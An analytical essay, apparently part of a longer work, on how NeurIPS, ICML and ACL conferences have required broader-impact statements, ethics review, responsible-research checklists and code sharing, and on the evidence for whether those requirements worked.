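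If the area chair shared a reviewer's ethical concern, the paper went to additional reviewers who knew both ethics and machine learning. Michael Littman, one of the organisers, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that the conference would accept such a paper only if these reviewers approved. NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, but it promised authors it would not reject a paper solely for a poor impact statement.

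Together these rules gave authors a reason to be brief. A paper could not be rejected for a thin statement, but a reviewer might flag it if the statement frankly described a dangerous use. Authors had little to gain from candour, though none of the studies of the statements shows that they held back for this reason.

### The thirteen papers that reached ethics advisers

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS sent 13 papers to its ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. It presumably accepted the other two unchanged.

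Thirteen papers are about one in 700 submissions, but the rest were not necessarily harmless. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to the advisers. A flagged paper with weak reviews was rejected as usual, and its authors could submit it elsewhere without hearing from an ethics expert. Reviewers were also flagging papers for the first time, using a one-sentence definition.

Still, the advisers' involvement changed the outcome for 11 of the 13 papers. The statements covered every paper but have no comparable result. Some of the difference comes from selection, since two people had found a problem with each of the 13 before the advisers saw it. The rest is probably because the advisers knew the subject and the program chairs could act on their advice.

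Expert review does not work well, however, when the experts have no agreed norms. Prunkl and colleagues describe a case from 2015 at SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks. Two researchers had measured internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test whether websites were reachable. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a note at the top about its ethical problems. A committee will probably find it even harder to agree about the possible uses of a general method than about an experiment that has already taken place.

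### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The researchers treated anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand to identify opt-outs. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of the papers, including 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous. The classification of those 74 makes little difference to the rate, which would be 7% if none were opt-outs and 11% if all were.

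The average statement was 169 words long, about a short paragraph, and the median was 138. The shortest were two words, "Not applicable". Authors' subject areas made more difference than where they worked:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
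| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization together accounted for 17% of the papers and about 43% of the opt-outs. Even so, three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement after NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Among the applied papers, statements averaged 265 words in health and only 166 in computer vision, which is surprisingly short for the field that makes face recognition possible.

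This pattern is reasonable if the aim is to catch harm from particular applications, because researchers who build a medical system can name the patients it might hurt. It is less suitable for AI safety, where the general-purpose methods developed in optimization matter most, because authors in that field opted out more than twice as often as average.

Differences by employer were small. Authors opted out in 11% of papers from universities alone, 9% of those with both university and company authors, and 7% of those from companies alone, though the last figure rests on eight statements. Statements were longer in papers with only American affiliations (182 words) than in papers with only Chinese ones (135 words). Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the countries, but also that authors write more in a language they find easy, and NeurIPS papers must be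 in English.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The most thorough statement therefore came from a team with its own specialists, which few teams have. The rule may not be the reason it was so thorough, since OpenAI had already published work in 2019 on the misuse of its previous model, GPT-2.

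### Which harms authors named

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in each statement, excluding negated words. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. About 80% of statements contained at least one negative word, and 37% contained a word for a limitation.

They call this a crude proxy. Another problem is that the model sentences NeurIPS offered contain both "positive" and "negative", so an author who copied them would be counted as discussing both kinds of effect without having thought about either. But closer reading supports the general result. Nanayakkara and colleagues, whose work Ashurst and colleagues summarise, analysed the content of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative effects, some declared that there were none and some mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed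 effects on their own technical field but not on society.

Authors who named harms mostly chose ones that the field had already discussed at length, though they could write about any consequence. Nanayakkara and colleagues found bias in 24% of their sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labour in 6%. Misalignment and loss of control are not on this list, although in 2020 NeurIPS included AI safety as a topic under the social aspects of machine learning. In the full set of statements the word "safety" appears 202 times, fewer than once in every nine statements, and some of these uses are probably about cars and robots.

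A broad question may even lead researchers to state their subfield's assumptions instead of questioning them. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examines 91 NeurIPS 2020 papers about attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The whole team first worked through 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction, and two coders then independently read each of the other 75. Most authors assumed that a more robust system is better and that attackers are in the wrong. But an attacker might be a protester trying to avoid face recognition, and a more robust system could then do more harm.

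### How much effort the statements took

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) used an anonymous online survey to study how researchers approached the statement. Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Recruitment was through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

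Most of the 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. At about an hour per paper, the statements for all 9,467 submissions would have taken about 9,500 hours, but an hour is little time for a team whose paper can take months. Thirty-one of the 37 wrote the statement without help from anyone outside their team of co-authors.

More than three-quarters of those who had submitted believed that reviewers ignored the statements entirely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 16 of the 37 were confident or very confident that theirs was adequate. These answers are compatible, since an author who expects nobody to check the statement has no reason to worry about it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said that the rule had made them think about their research, the benefit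 that some of its supporters valued most.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) looked at statements in early versions of the papers, before the conference. According to Ashurst and colleagues, they found some encouraging trends. But Boyarskaya and her co-authors also stress that failures and harms are hard to foresee, a difficulty that more effort from authors would only partly solve.

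### Four hoped-for gains

Prunkl and colleagues wrote their analysis before anyone had studied the final statements in full. They list four possible gains: anticipation of harm, action to prevent it, reflection by researchers, and coordination between people who need to deal with it. Ashurst and colleagues find evidence in the statements for only reflection and coordination.

Researchers know their own methods better than outsiders do, so they might notice a danger before a regulator or journalist does. The 2020 statements show little sign of this, because their common themes were already well known. The studies appeared too soon to check predictions against events. Six years later, someone could check which of the predicted harms happened and whether those predictions were specific enough to be useful.

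An author who foresees harm while writing a broader-impact statement might change the project, and a policymaker who reads the statement might prepare for that harm. But NeurIPS asked for the statement after the research was done, whereas university ethics boards review human-subjects studies before they begin and some funders ask about social effects in the grant application. The clearest changes in 2020 were revised statements and withdrawn datasets, which ethics advisers helped bring about.

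Nine in ten papers had more than an opt-out, although a one-line disclaimer would have been enough for many of them. Before the rule, one influential paper in a hundred had discussed potential harm. The two figures come from different kinds of papers and different methods, but authors clearly wrote about consequences far more often once they had to. How much they thought about them is harder to tell. In a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things". The requirement did get some survey respondents to do so, but an hour at the end of a project does not allow for much thought.

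The statements show roughly which harms machine learning researchers recognise, and so which they overlook, which is useful to anyone planning research or training. There is less evidence that the rule brought different kinds of experts together. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of respondents sought outside support, but that was six people.

### Six feared harms

The list of possible harms is longer: poor-quality statements, trivial treatment of ethics, resentment, a false sense of security, unintended signals and polarisation. The evidence for these harms is also uneven.

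Ashurst and colleagues take the short, mostly favourable statements as evidence of poor quality. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, go further and cite Ashurst's study as showing that the quality was "spotty at best". That study measured length, opt-outs and vocabulary, but did not grade the statements for accuracy or insight. A good account of a narrow method's risks might need only 60 words, and a longer statement can be padded. Most of the statements were probably weak, given how little time authors spent on them, but these studies did not check whether they were true.

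One fear was that the statements would trivialise ethics, because authors might conclude that a paragraph was enough to settle the consequences of their work. Very short statements could be a sign of this, but their authors may also have thought the exercise pointless or really had nothing to add. There is clearer evidence of resentment. Some survey respondents called the statement a bureaucratic constraint and a burden on overworked people, and there was some backlash on social media. The survey cannot show how common this view was. Respondents were mainly split over the wording, with 56% against the "broader impact" framing and 44% in favour, and some who objected to it still thought that the subject mattered.

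None of the studies tested whether a favourable statement gave readers a false sense of security. Prunkl and colleagues worried that a separate section would send unintended signals, making ethics look like an afterthought and individual authors look like the right people to judge it. Some respondents did say they were not qualified to judge ethics. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, had dropped a comparable section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal.

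Polarisation would show up as a division between groups of researchers. In the survey, views on the framing were split in much the same way among academics as among company researchers, and among people who had submitted as among those who had not. Researchers early or midway in their careers liked it better than students and senior researchers did. The survey had 50 respondents, so all of these comparisons are weak evidence. A discussion on LessWrong showed at least a hint of political division. Ofer (2020) quoted the new rule there in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, and Wei Dai, a regular contributor, replied by asking whether "wokeness" might eventually lead the field to a better morality or would collapse after doing a lot of damage.

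### Why authors found the task hard

Some of the statements' weakness was predictable from an earlier British experiment that Prunkl and colleagues describe. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, asked nanoscience researchers applying for grants to list the risks of their projects, including effects on health, the environment and society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had dealt with larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into the project.

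The nanoscientists wrote their answers before the work began, and those answers could affect whether they got the money. They still struggled, despite these advantages over the NeurIPS authors. This suggests that stronger incentives alone would not have fixed the 2020 statements, since people cannot write a good analysis of a subject they do not know. Guidance would have helped. In the survey, 92% said that examples would be the most useful aid, but NeurIPS had linked to only one example paper and a few guides by others. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors took "impact" to mean only benefits, as grant applications often do, while others discussed only effects within six months or wrote about reproducibility.

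Pressure from employers may also have mattered. About 38% of the papers had at least one author from a company, and a company may not want its staff to describe how its products could cause harm. Deng and colleagues later interviewed 25 researchers at companies and found that a culture of speed and innovation, a lack of support and misconceptions about social impact made it harder to assess harm. Under those conditions, a short, positive statement is the easiest to write, but the interviews do not show that any company altered a statement in 2020.

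Each of these problems would probably be worse if papers had to include a statement on AI safety. Bias and privacy had a large literature in 2020, and most authors had at least heard of them. For AI safety, authors might have to say whether a training method makes deception more likely, which even safety specialists find difficult to measure.

### Why the separate statement ended after a year

The program chairs for 2021 called the 2020 rule a huge step forward, but they replaced the separate section with a paper checklist that included a question about negative effects. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 paper checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that they read authors' feedback, followed a workshop on broader impacts and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in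 how to discuss it.

The chairs also wanted authors to think about harm while writing the paper instead of adding a section at the end, which addressed one of the faults of the 2020 rule. But this made the results harder to study, because authors could now put the discussion anywhere or leave it out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2022) analysed 231 statements from 2021, when NeurIPS encouraged but no longer required them. Authors who write voluntarily are likely to be more interested in the subject, so a comparison with 2020 would not show whether the new approach worked better.

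Littman had told VentureBeat that the organisers expected norms for the statements to take shape over several conferences. Survey respondents had asked for examples, and authors in 2021 would have had 1,898 to learn from. They could also have copied them, and one respondent expected the statements to become pro forma once people could look through old papers for "inspiration". The rule lasted only one year, so it is impossible to tell which would have happened.

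One year showed that almost all authors will comply with a requirement even when they expect no penalty for doing it badly, and that most will do it quickly and on their own. It could not show whether writing the statement influenced their next project, because the rule applied to everyone at NeurIPS and left no comparison group there. Researchers could have compared papers from another conference that year, or followed the same authors over time. NeurIPS could also have asked a random half of its authors for a detailed safety analysis and the other half for the usual statement, then had specialists grade both without knowing which was which. NeurIPS had already run a controlled test of its desk rejections that year, so an experiment on its authors would have had a precedent.

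## Checklists, ethics review and one-sentence statements since 2021

NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate broader-impact statement after 2020, but it kept asking about harm through the paper checklist and ethics review. Authors could now choose whether to write about negative effects. Reviewers still had to say whether the authors had dealt adequately with negative social impact and whether the paper needed ethics review, according to the 2021 review form reprinted in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

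ICML requires an impact statement but supplies wording that authors may copy. The ACL conferences require a section on limitations and a checklist of 23 questions. Thousands of papers a year now go through each system, which provides much more evidence about general requirements than one year of NeurIPS statements could.

### A paper's path through NeurIPS in 2026

Suppose the two students with the cheaper training method also release a language model and submit their paper to NeurIPS 2026. Three of their checklist answers concern harm: whether the research conforms to the conference's Code of Ethics, whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society, and, if the model carries a high risk of misuse, whether it describes safeguards.

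A "yes" to the question about impacts means only that the paper discusses them, however well or badly. NeurIPS counts a discussion in the main text towards the page limit, which it did not do for the 2020 statement. Authors may therefore have to cut a paragraph about the method to fit a frank one about misuse, unless they put the discussion of misuse in an appendix, which reviewers do not have to read.

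Two preprints from 2026 give examples of the answers, though they cannot show what is typical. *ARA*, on using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, answers only that its authors reviewed and followed the Code of Ethics. *ReviewGuard*, on peer review with the help of language models, states under ethics that its authors identified no negative impacts on society. Its next answer contradicts this by naming two: researchers might game the system by farming citations, and people might rely too much on automated scores.

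According to the NeurIPS checklist's instructions, reviewers and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version of the checklist with the paper. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on an AI exercise coach, reproduces these instructions.

The Code of Ethics contains a few bans and many things for authors to consider. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity. On safety more generally, authors only "should consider" foreseeable harm. NeurIPS may respond to a violation by withdrawing a published paper and informing the authors' employers, but it would be very hard to prove that someone had failed to consider a danger.

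For models with a high risk of misuse, the code calls for "necessary safeguards" on release, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. That agreement is weak protection against anyone who intends harm, and nobody can enforce it once people have copied the model. The code does not require authors to test whether a safeguard works.

A reviewer who sees a clear ethical problem with the students' model reports it to the area chair, with no need for ethics review. A reviewer who wants an expert opinion flags the paper for ethics review instead, and NeurIPS asks that reviewer not to lower the paper's score as well. Scores of 5 and 6 are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and NeurIPS gives such considerations as one reason for a 1, the lowest score, so under the written rules an ethical problem can lead to rejection.

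Ethics reviewers had two weeks in July 2026 for their main round, followed by an emergency period until 13 August. They effectively join the paper's committee as advisers, and the authors can reply to them. In 2024, NeurIPS limited them to evaluating the ethical risks that the first reviewers had flagged. If a reviewer ticked the box for copyright because of the students' training data, nobody would have to ask whether the new method weakened the model's safety training.

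When NeurIPS accepts a paper, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects researchers from public accusations that may be unfounded, but it also makes the system hard to study. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed 231 impact statements from 2021 together with the public ethics reviews. These documents can show how authors write about responsibility for harm and discuss it with ethics reviewers, but not how often ethics review works, because authors have a reason to keep embarrassing reviews private.

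### Which papers reviewers flag

In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, the organisers Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) write that they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, unlike in 2020, because researchers who submitted technically weak papers could also learn from the comments. They wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them.

The counts below come from that retrospective and from the one by NeurIPS (2023). A paper can appear under several concerns.

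| Main track | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 9,122 | 10,411 | 12,345 |
| Flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |
| Share of submissions | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
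| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |

The number of papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track. A year later, the new chairs reported 362 and 112 without explaining the difference.

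Reviewers raised bias in 31% of flagged papers in 2023, compared with 13% in 2022, or about 2.4 times as often. The 2023 chairs wrote that the rate had nearly tripled, but they divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. Some of the increase is due to a change in the form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming a concern. They named none for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for another 38. In 2023 they had to choose at least one.

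None of these categories is AI safety, so the counts don't measure how often reviewers worried about it. For a model that helps people build weapons, a reviewer might have chosen "security" or "inappropriate applications". Bengio and colleagues describe the common problems in more detail: generators of realistic fake content, face and voice recognition, withdrawn datasets, mistreated data workers, and attacks on public systems whose operators had not been warned. Several of these are forms of misuse, but none is misalignment or loss of control, which were also missing from the themes researchers found in the 2020 statements.

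The ethics reviewers' expertise also did not match the issues that came up in papers. In 2021, 92 of the 105 reviewers had expertise in bias and fairness and only 13 in law, but reviewers flagged bias and fairness in 34 papers and legal issues came up in 28. A conference that wanted ethics reviewers to judge misalignment would have to recruit people with that expertise.

Recruitment of ethics reviewers has generally gone well. The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 641 for 21,575 submissions, or one for every 34 papers, compared with one for every 87 in 2021. It does not give how many papers were flagged.

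In the datasets track, the share of flagged papers fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The 2023 chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers could also have become better at using the flag. Luccioni and colleagues had found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 flagged dataset papers they counted, so fewer needless flags could explain much of the fall. A count of confirmed problems would help separate the two explanations, but the 2023 figures cover only flags.

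### How far reviewers agree

Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. At NeurIPS in 2021, only 8 papers had flags from more than one reviewer. That year the conference also gave 882 papers to two independent committees to test how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't purely random. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

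Ethics reviewers agreed more often, but their task was easier because they saw only papers that someone had already picked out. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found an issue in 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. This is a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In about 35% of cases, they also disagreed on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

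Some of the flags were mistakes. In 2021, a few reviewers flagged papers because the results were poorly presented. In 2022, the chairs read all 115 main-track papers that had a flag but no stated concern, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Those 103 were about a quarter of the 419 flagged papers. The share of mistaken flags could be higher, because the published count of false alarms covers only the 115.

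Cases that reviewers missed are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on generating faces or voices, and found papers that no reviewer had flagged. A keyword search works well for a dataset with a distinctive name, such as Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew, but there is no such keyword for a training method that makes a model more likely to deceive its users.

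### What ethics review changed

In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one because the authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. Ethics reviewers wrote at least 452 reviews that year, or about 50 for each of these nine decisions.

The process was less wasteful than this ratio suggests, because many ethics reviewers recommended smaller changes, such as a discussion of misuse, another experiment or a different dataset. Authors replied to 31% of the reviews, and some said they had improved their papers as a result. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions, but this gap does not measure the effect of ethics review, since some reviewers had flagged papers they disliked for other reasons.

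Serious problems were more concentrated in dataset papers. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 dataset papers in 2022. They considered the issues minor in 2 papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in 4 to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Ethics reviewers can examine a dataset's history, including where the data came from and whether people consented, and can judge it with more confidence than an algorithm's future uses.

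ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe an extra step, in which the ethics chairs screened flagged papers before asking anyone for a full review. Reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the chairs found that 75 needed a full review. Of the 56 papers with published decisions, 1 had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues and 4 deserved rejection. With only one false alarm among these, the ethics reviewers could spend their time on real problems. To prevent careless flags, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* also require anyone who flags a paper to say why. At NeurIPS in 2022, more than 112 of the main-track flags came with no explanation.

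At ACL, authors see their reviews before deciding whether to submit a paper to the conference. They submitted 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only 7 of those with major ones. ACL accepted 3 of these 7, and did not accept the only paper submitted despite a recommendation to reject it. Authors who didn't submit may have stopped to fix the problems, gone to another conference where nobody would know about the review, or received poor technical reviews as well.

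Attacks on language models were among the most frequent subjects at ACL. The ethics committee advised researchers to follow the computer security custom of giving a company the chance to fix a weakness before publishing it. The committee could recommend this specialist community's norm to language researchers who had never attended a security conference.

### The statement that ICML lets authors copy

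In 2026, ICML still required every author to discuss the potential broader impact of their work. Its call for papers repeats NeurIPS's wording from 2020 almost exactly and links to a guide written for that conference. The statement goes in its own section, which does not count toward the page limit.

ICML considers a substantial discussion unnecessary if the consequences are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Authors may then copy, word for word, a short statement that the goal of the work is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

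ICML's statement can almost never be false, because authors who use it acknowledge that their work has consequences for society and report only that they don't feel a need to name them. The boilerplate that NeurIPS offered in 2020 let theorists state that they foresaw no such consequences, which a reviewer could at least dispute.

Letting authors copy a standard sentence has some advantages. Authors with nothing useful to add save an hour, reviewers have less to read, and a statement in an author's own words stands out. Copying the sentence carelessly still has some risk, because ICML warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. Reviewers also still have to consider societal impact, because the ICML 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), includes a question about it.

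However, the exemption covers the general-purpose methods that matter most for AI safety, because the best-established consequence of advancing machine learning is that AI systems become more capable. The students with the cheaper training method could copy the statement in good faith.

There seems to be no published count of how many authors copy the statement, although a text search of accepted papers would provide one. From 2026, ICML also publishes the original submission and the reviews of each accepted paper, so researchers could check whether anyone objected to a copied statement and whether the authors replaced it.

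### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

In 2025, EMNLP, a language-processing conference in the ACL family, released the checklists of its accepted papers, which conferences in this family do not normally do. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, with 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track that usually takes narrower work.

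The checklist has 5 main questions, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and 18 detailed questions under them. Authors who answer "yes" to a detailed question name the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" explain why. "Not applicable" needs no explanation. Jinnath and Zhao extracted the answers with software and a language model, then checked those for 71 papers against the original files. They found only three errors in 2,911 items.

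Their main finding is that 53% of authors "dismissed" the potential risks of their work, meaning that they did not answer "yes" when asked whether their paper discussed any risks. The answer seems to have been "no" for only 223 main-track papers, about 12%. For the remaining 40% or so, it must have been "not applicable", which is the quickest answer to give. Some of those authors probably gave the question no thought, but others may have written a harmless paper on grammar, and the data don't distinguish between these cases.

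Jinnath and Zhao also call 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers inadequate because they contain ten words or fewer. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were empty, which is a clear failure, but the other 721 that failed were only short. A sample explanation in the study's appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", answers the question but would fail because it has eight words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge this weakness but still recommend a minimum word count, which would probably encourage padding.

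The evidence of carelessness is better. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" or "not applicable" to a main question and then "yes" to a question beneath it. (The abstract gives 6%, which does not match the study's table.) In Findings the rate was 18.1%. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that an online form could prevent these contradictions by hiding questions that no longer apply. But the contradictions also show that many authors did not reread their answers, and that nobody made them correct the mistakes before publication.

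Jinnath and Zhao conclude that authors treat ethics as an afterthought, partly because checklist answers about human participants cite different sections than answers about experiments do. This is weak evidence, since papers normally describe annotators and experiments in separate sections. They also count only a "yes" as compliance, so a paper without human participants lowers the compliance rate for questions that don't apply to it.

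In their comparison of explanations, 17.1% of authors who answered "no" to the question about risks left the explanation blank, versus 3.1% for the question about using AI assistants. This suggests that authors can explain themselves when they think a reader might care.

### Whether the requirements are a formality

The best evidence that authors treat these requirements as a formality comes from comparing two rules for the same papers. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examines the limitations section that the ACL conferences have required since EMNLP 2022. Of roughly 16,000 papers accepted under this rule, only 95 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. By EMNLP 2025, every accepted paper had the section. For potential risks, authors only had to answer a checklist question, and fewer than half of the main-track authors at EMNLP 2025 said they had discussed them.

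Limitations are easier to write about than risks, because authors know where their own experiments fell short. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the type of rule matters a great deal. Authors write a compulsory section but skip an optional discussion if the form makes that easy. Jinnath and Zhao also found papers whose authors answered "yes" on risks but cited a limitations section that covered only technical details, so the share of papers that discuss risks is probably lower than the checklists suggest. If the conferences made a risk section compulsory, nearly every paper would soon have one, but the hurried statements of 2020 give little reason to expect much from it.

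Ethics review has caught some papers that could do serious harm. NeurIPS changed or stopped nine papers in 2021, and the chairs found four severe cases among the 2022 datasets. Defenders of the current system can argue that it does not need good answers from everyone, as long as it catches the few dangerous papers. But reviewers, ethics reviewers and keyword searches deserve most of the credit. None of the retrospectives describes a case that came to light because of a checklist answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that ethics reviewers in practice had to read whole papers because the checklists' section references were not enough.

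The other defence is that checklists teach norms, so that a researcher who has answered the same question on ten papers begins to think about it before starting the eleventh. This is plausible, and reporting habits seem to affect a paper's chances of acceptance. Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to language conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. But careful researchers may simply write better papers and also tick more boxes, and some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. These reviews can influence a project before it is finished, which a conference cannot do, but they copy the expert review rather than the checklist.

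NeurIPS could fairly easily test how much the checklist helps reviewers find real problems. It could again send several hundred papers to two committees, show the checklist to only one, and compare how many real problems each committee found. The conference already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year.

Software may improve checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model examined authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. The organisers kept the tool from reviewers to avoid biasing them. Such a tool could easily point out that an author has denied any negative impact in one answer and listed two in the next. It could also write a convincing answer for an author who has not thought about the question, which would make careless answers harder for reviewers to recognise.

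Better checklist answers and more ethics reviewers would do little to address the safety effects of a general training method, because the current questions are about what authors discussed, and an expert looks at a problem only after a reviewer notices it. A more useful checklist would require authors to report a safety test of models trained with and without their method. Even a reviewer with no background in AI safety could check that both results were there.

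## Code and dataset documentation: requirements that can be checked

The main machine learning conferences already have requirements that a reviewer can check without special expertise, though these cover code and data, not safety. A reviewer can follow a link to see whether the code is there, and a program can check whether a dataset has a licence. NeurIPS introduced a code policy of this kind in 2019 and a stricter dataset policy in 2025.

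### The 2019 reproducibility programme

An experiment is reproducible if someone else can repeat it with the same code and data and get similar results. Machine learning researchers often failed to reproduce each other's results, partly because the code was missing. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS took in 2019: a code policy, a reproducibility checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

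The NeurIPS code policy was to "expect (but not require)" code for accepted papers with experiments on a new algorithm, and only by the deadline for the final version. Researchers had objected that some datasets are confidential, that company code contains trade secrets, that reviewers cannot afford to repeat the largest experiments, and that shared code can spread mistakes. Because sharing was voluntary, anyone with such a reason could decline.

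Authors had to complete the checklist, but their answers were not always convincing. They said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply to 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% probably had experiments that needed error bars. About a third of reviewers (34%) found the answers useful.

Reviewers did not always check even the simple claim that code was provided. Authors made this claim for about 40% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, either the code was missing or no reviewer noticed it. Reviewers who knew that code was available looked at it 43% of the time, and more than half of those who looked found it useful.

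The volunteers' challenge was a much stronger check because it tested the results themselves. But NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers that year, and participants signed up to reproduce only 173. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The challenge is an official NeurIPS track in 2026, and *MLRC 2026* (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2026) lists 16 accepted papers.

### Whether the code policy worked

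Fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The checklist may not explain the whole increase, because ICML reached 67% in 2019 without one, by encouraging authors to share code and considering its availability in decisions. The 2018 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because NeurIPS had already tried the checklist on the final versions of that year's papers. Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

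In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for seven kinds of information, such as code, datasets and hardware, in 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. They fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after each conference introduced a reproducibility checklist or similar guideline. Code sharing at NeurIPS grew by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 after it. Across the seven kinds of information and five conferences, growth was faster after the guidelines in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

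This is good evidence that code sharing was already becoming normal. However, comparing slopes can miss a one-time jump between 2018 and 2019, because it would fall in the gap between the two lines. For the five conferences together, the fitted rates imply a rise of about 17 points from 2014 to 2018 and 29 points from 2019 to 2024. The total rise was 56 points, which leaves about 10 for the single year in which NeurIPS and ICML introduced their code policies. This estimate is rough, since the yearly figures do not lie exactly on the lines, but it suggests that the policies may have increased code sharing beyond the existing trend.

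Hardware reporting is the clearest exception to the finding that checklists changed little. At NeurIPS, the share of papers specifying their hardware grew by 0.81 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.74 after it, and growth also sped up at the other four conferences. A reminder may be all authors need here, since they know which chips they used and can name them in one sentence, but safety information is rarely this easy to supply.

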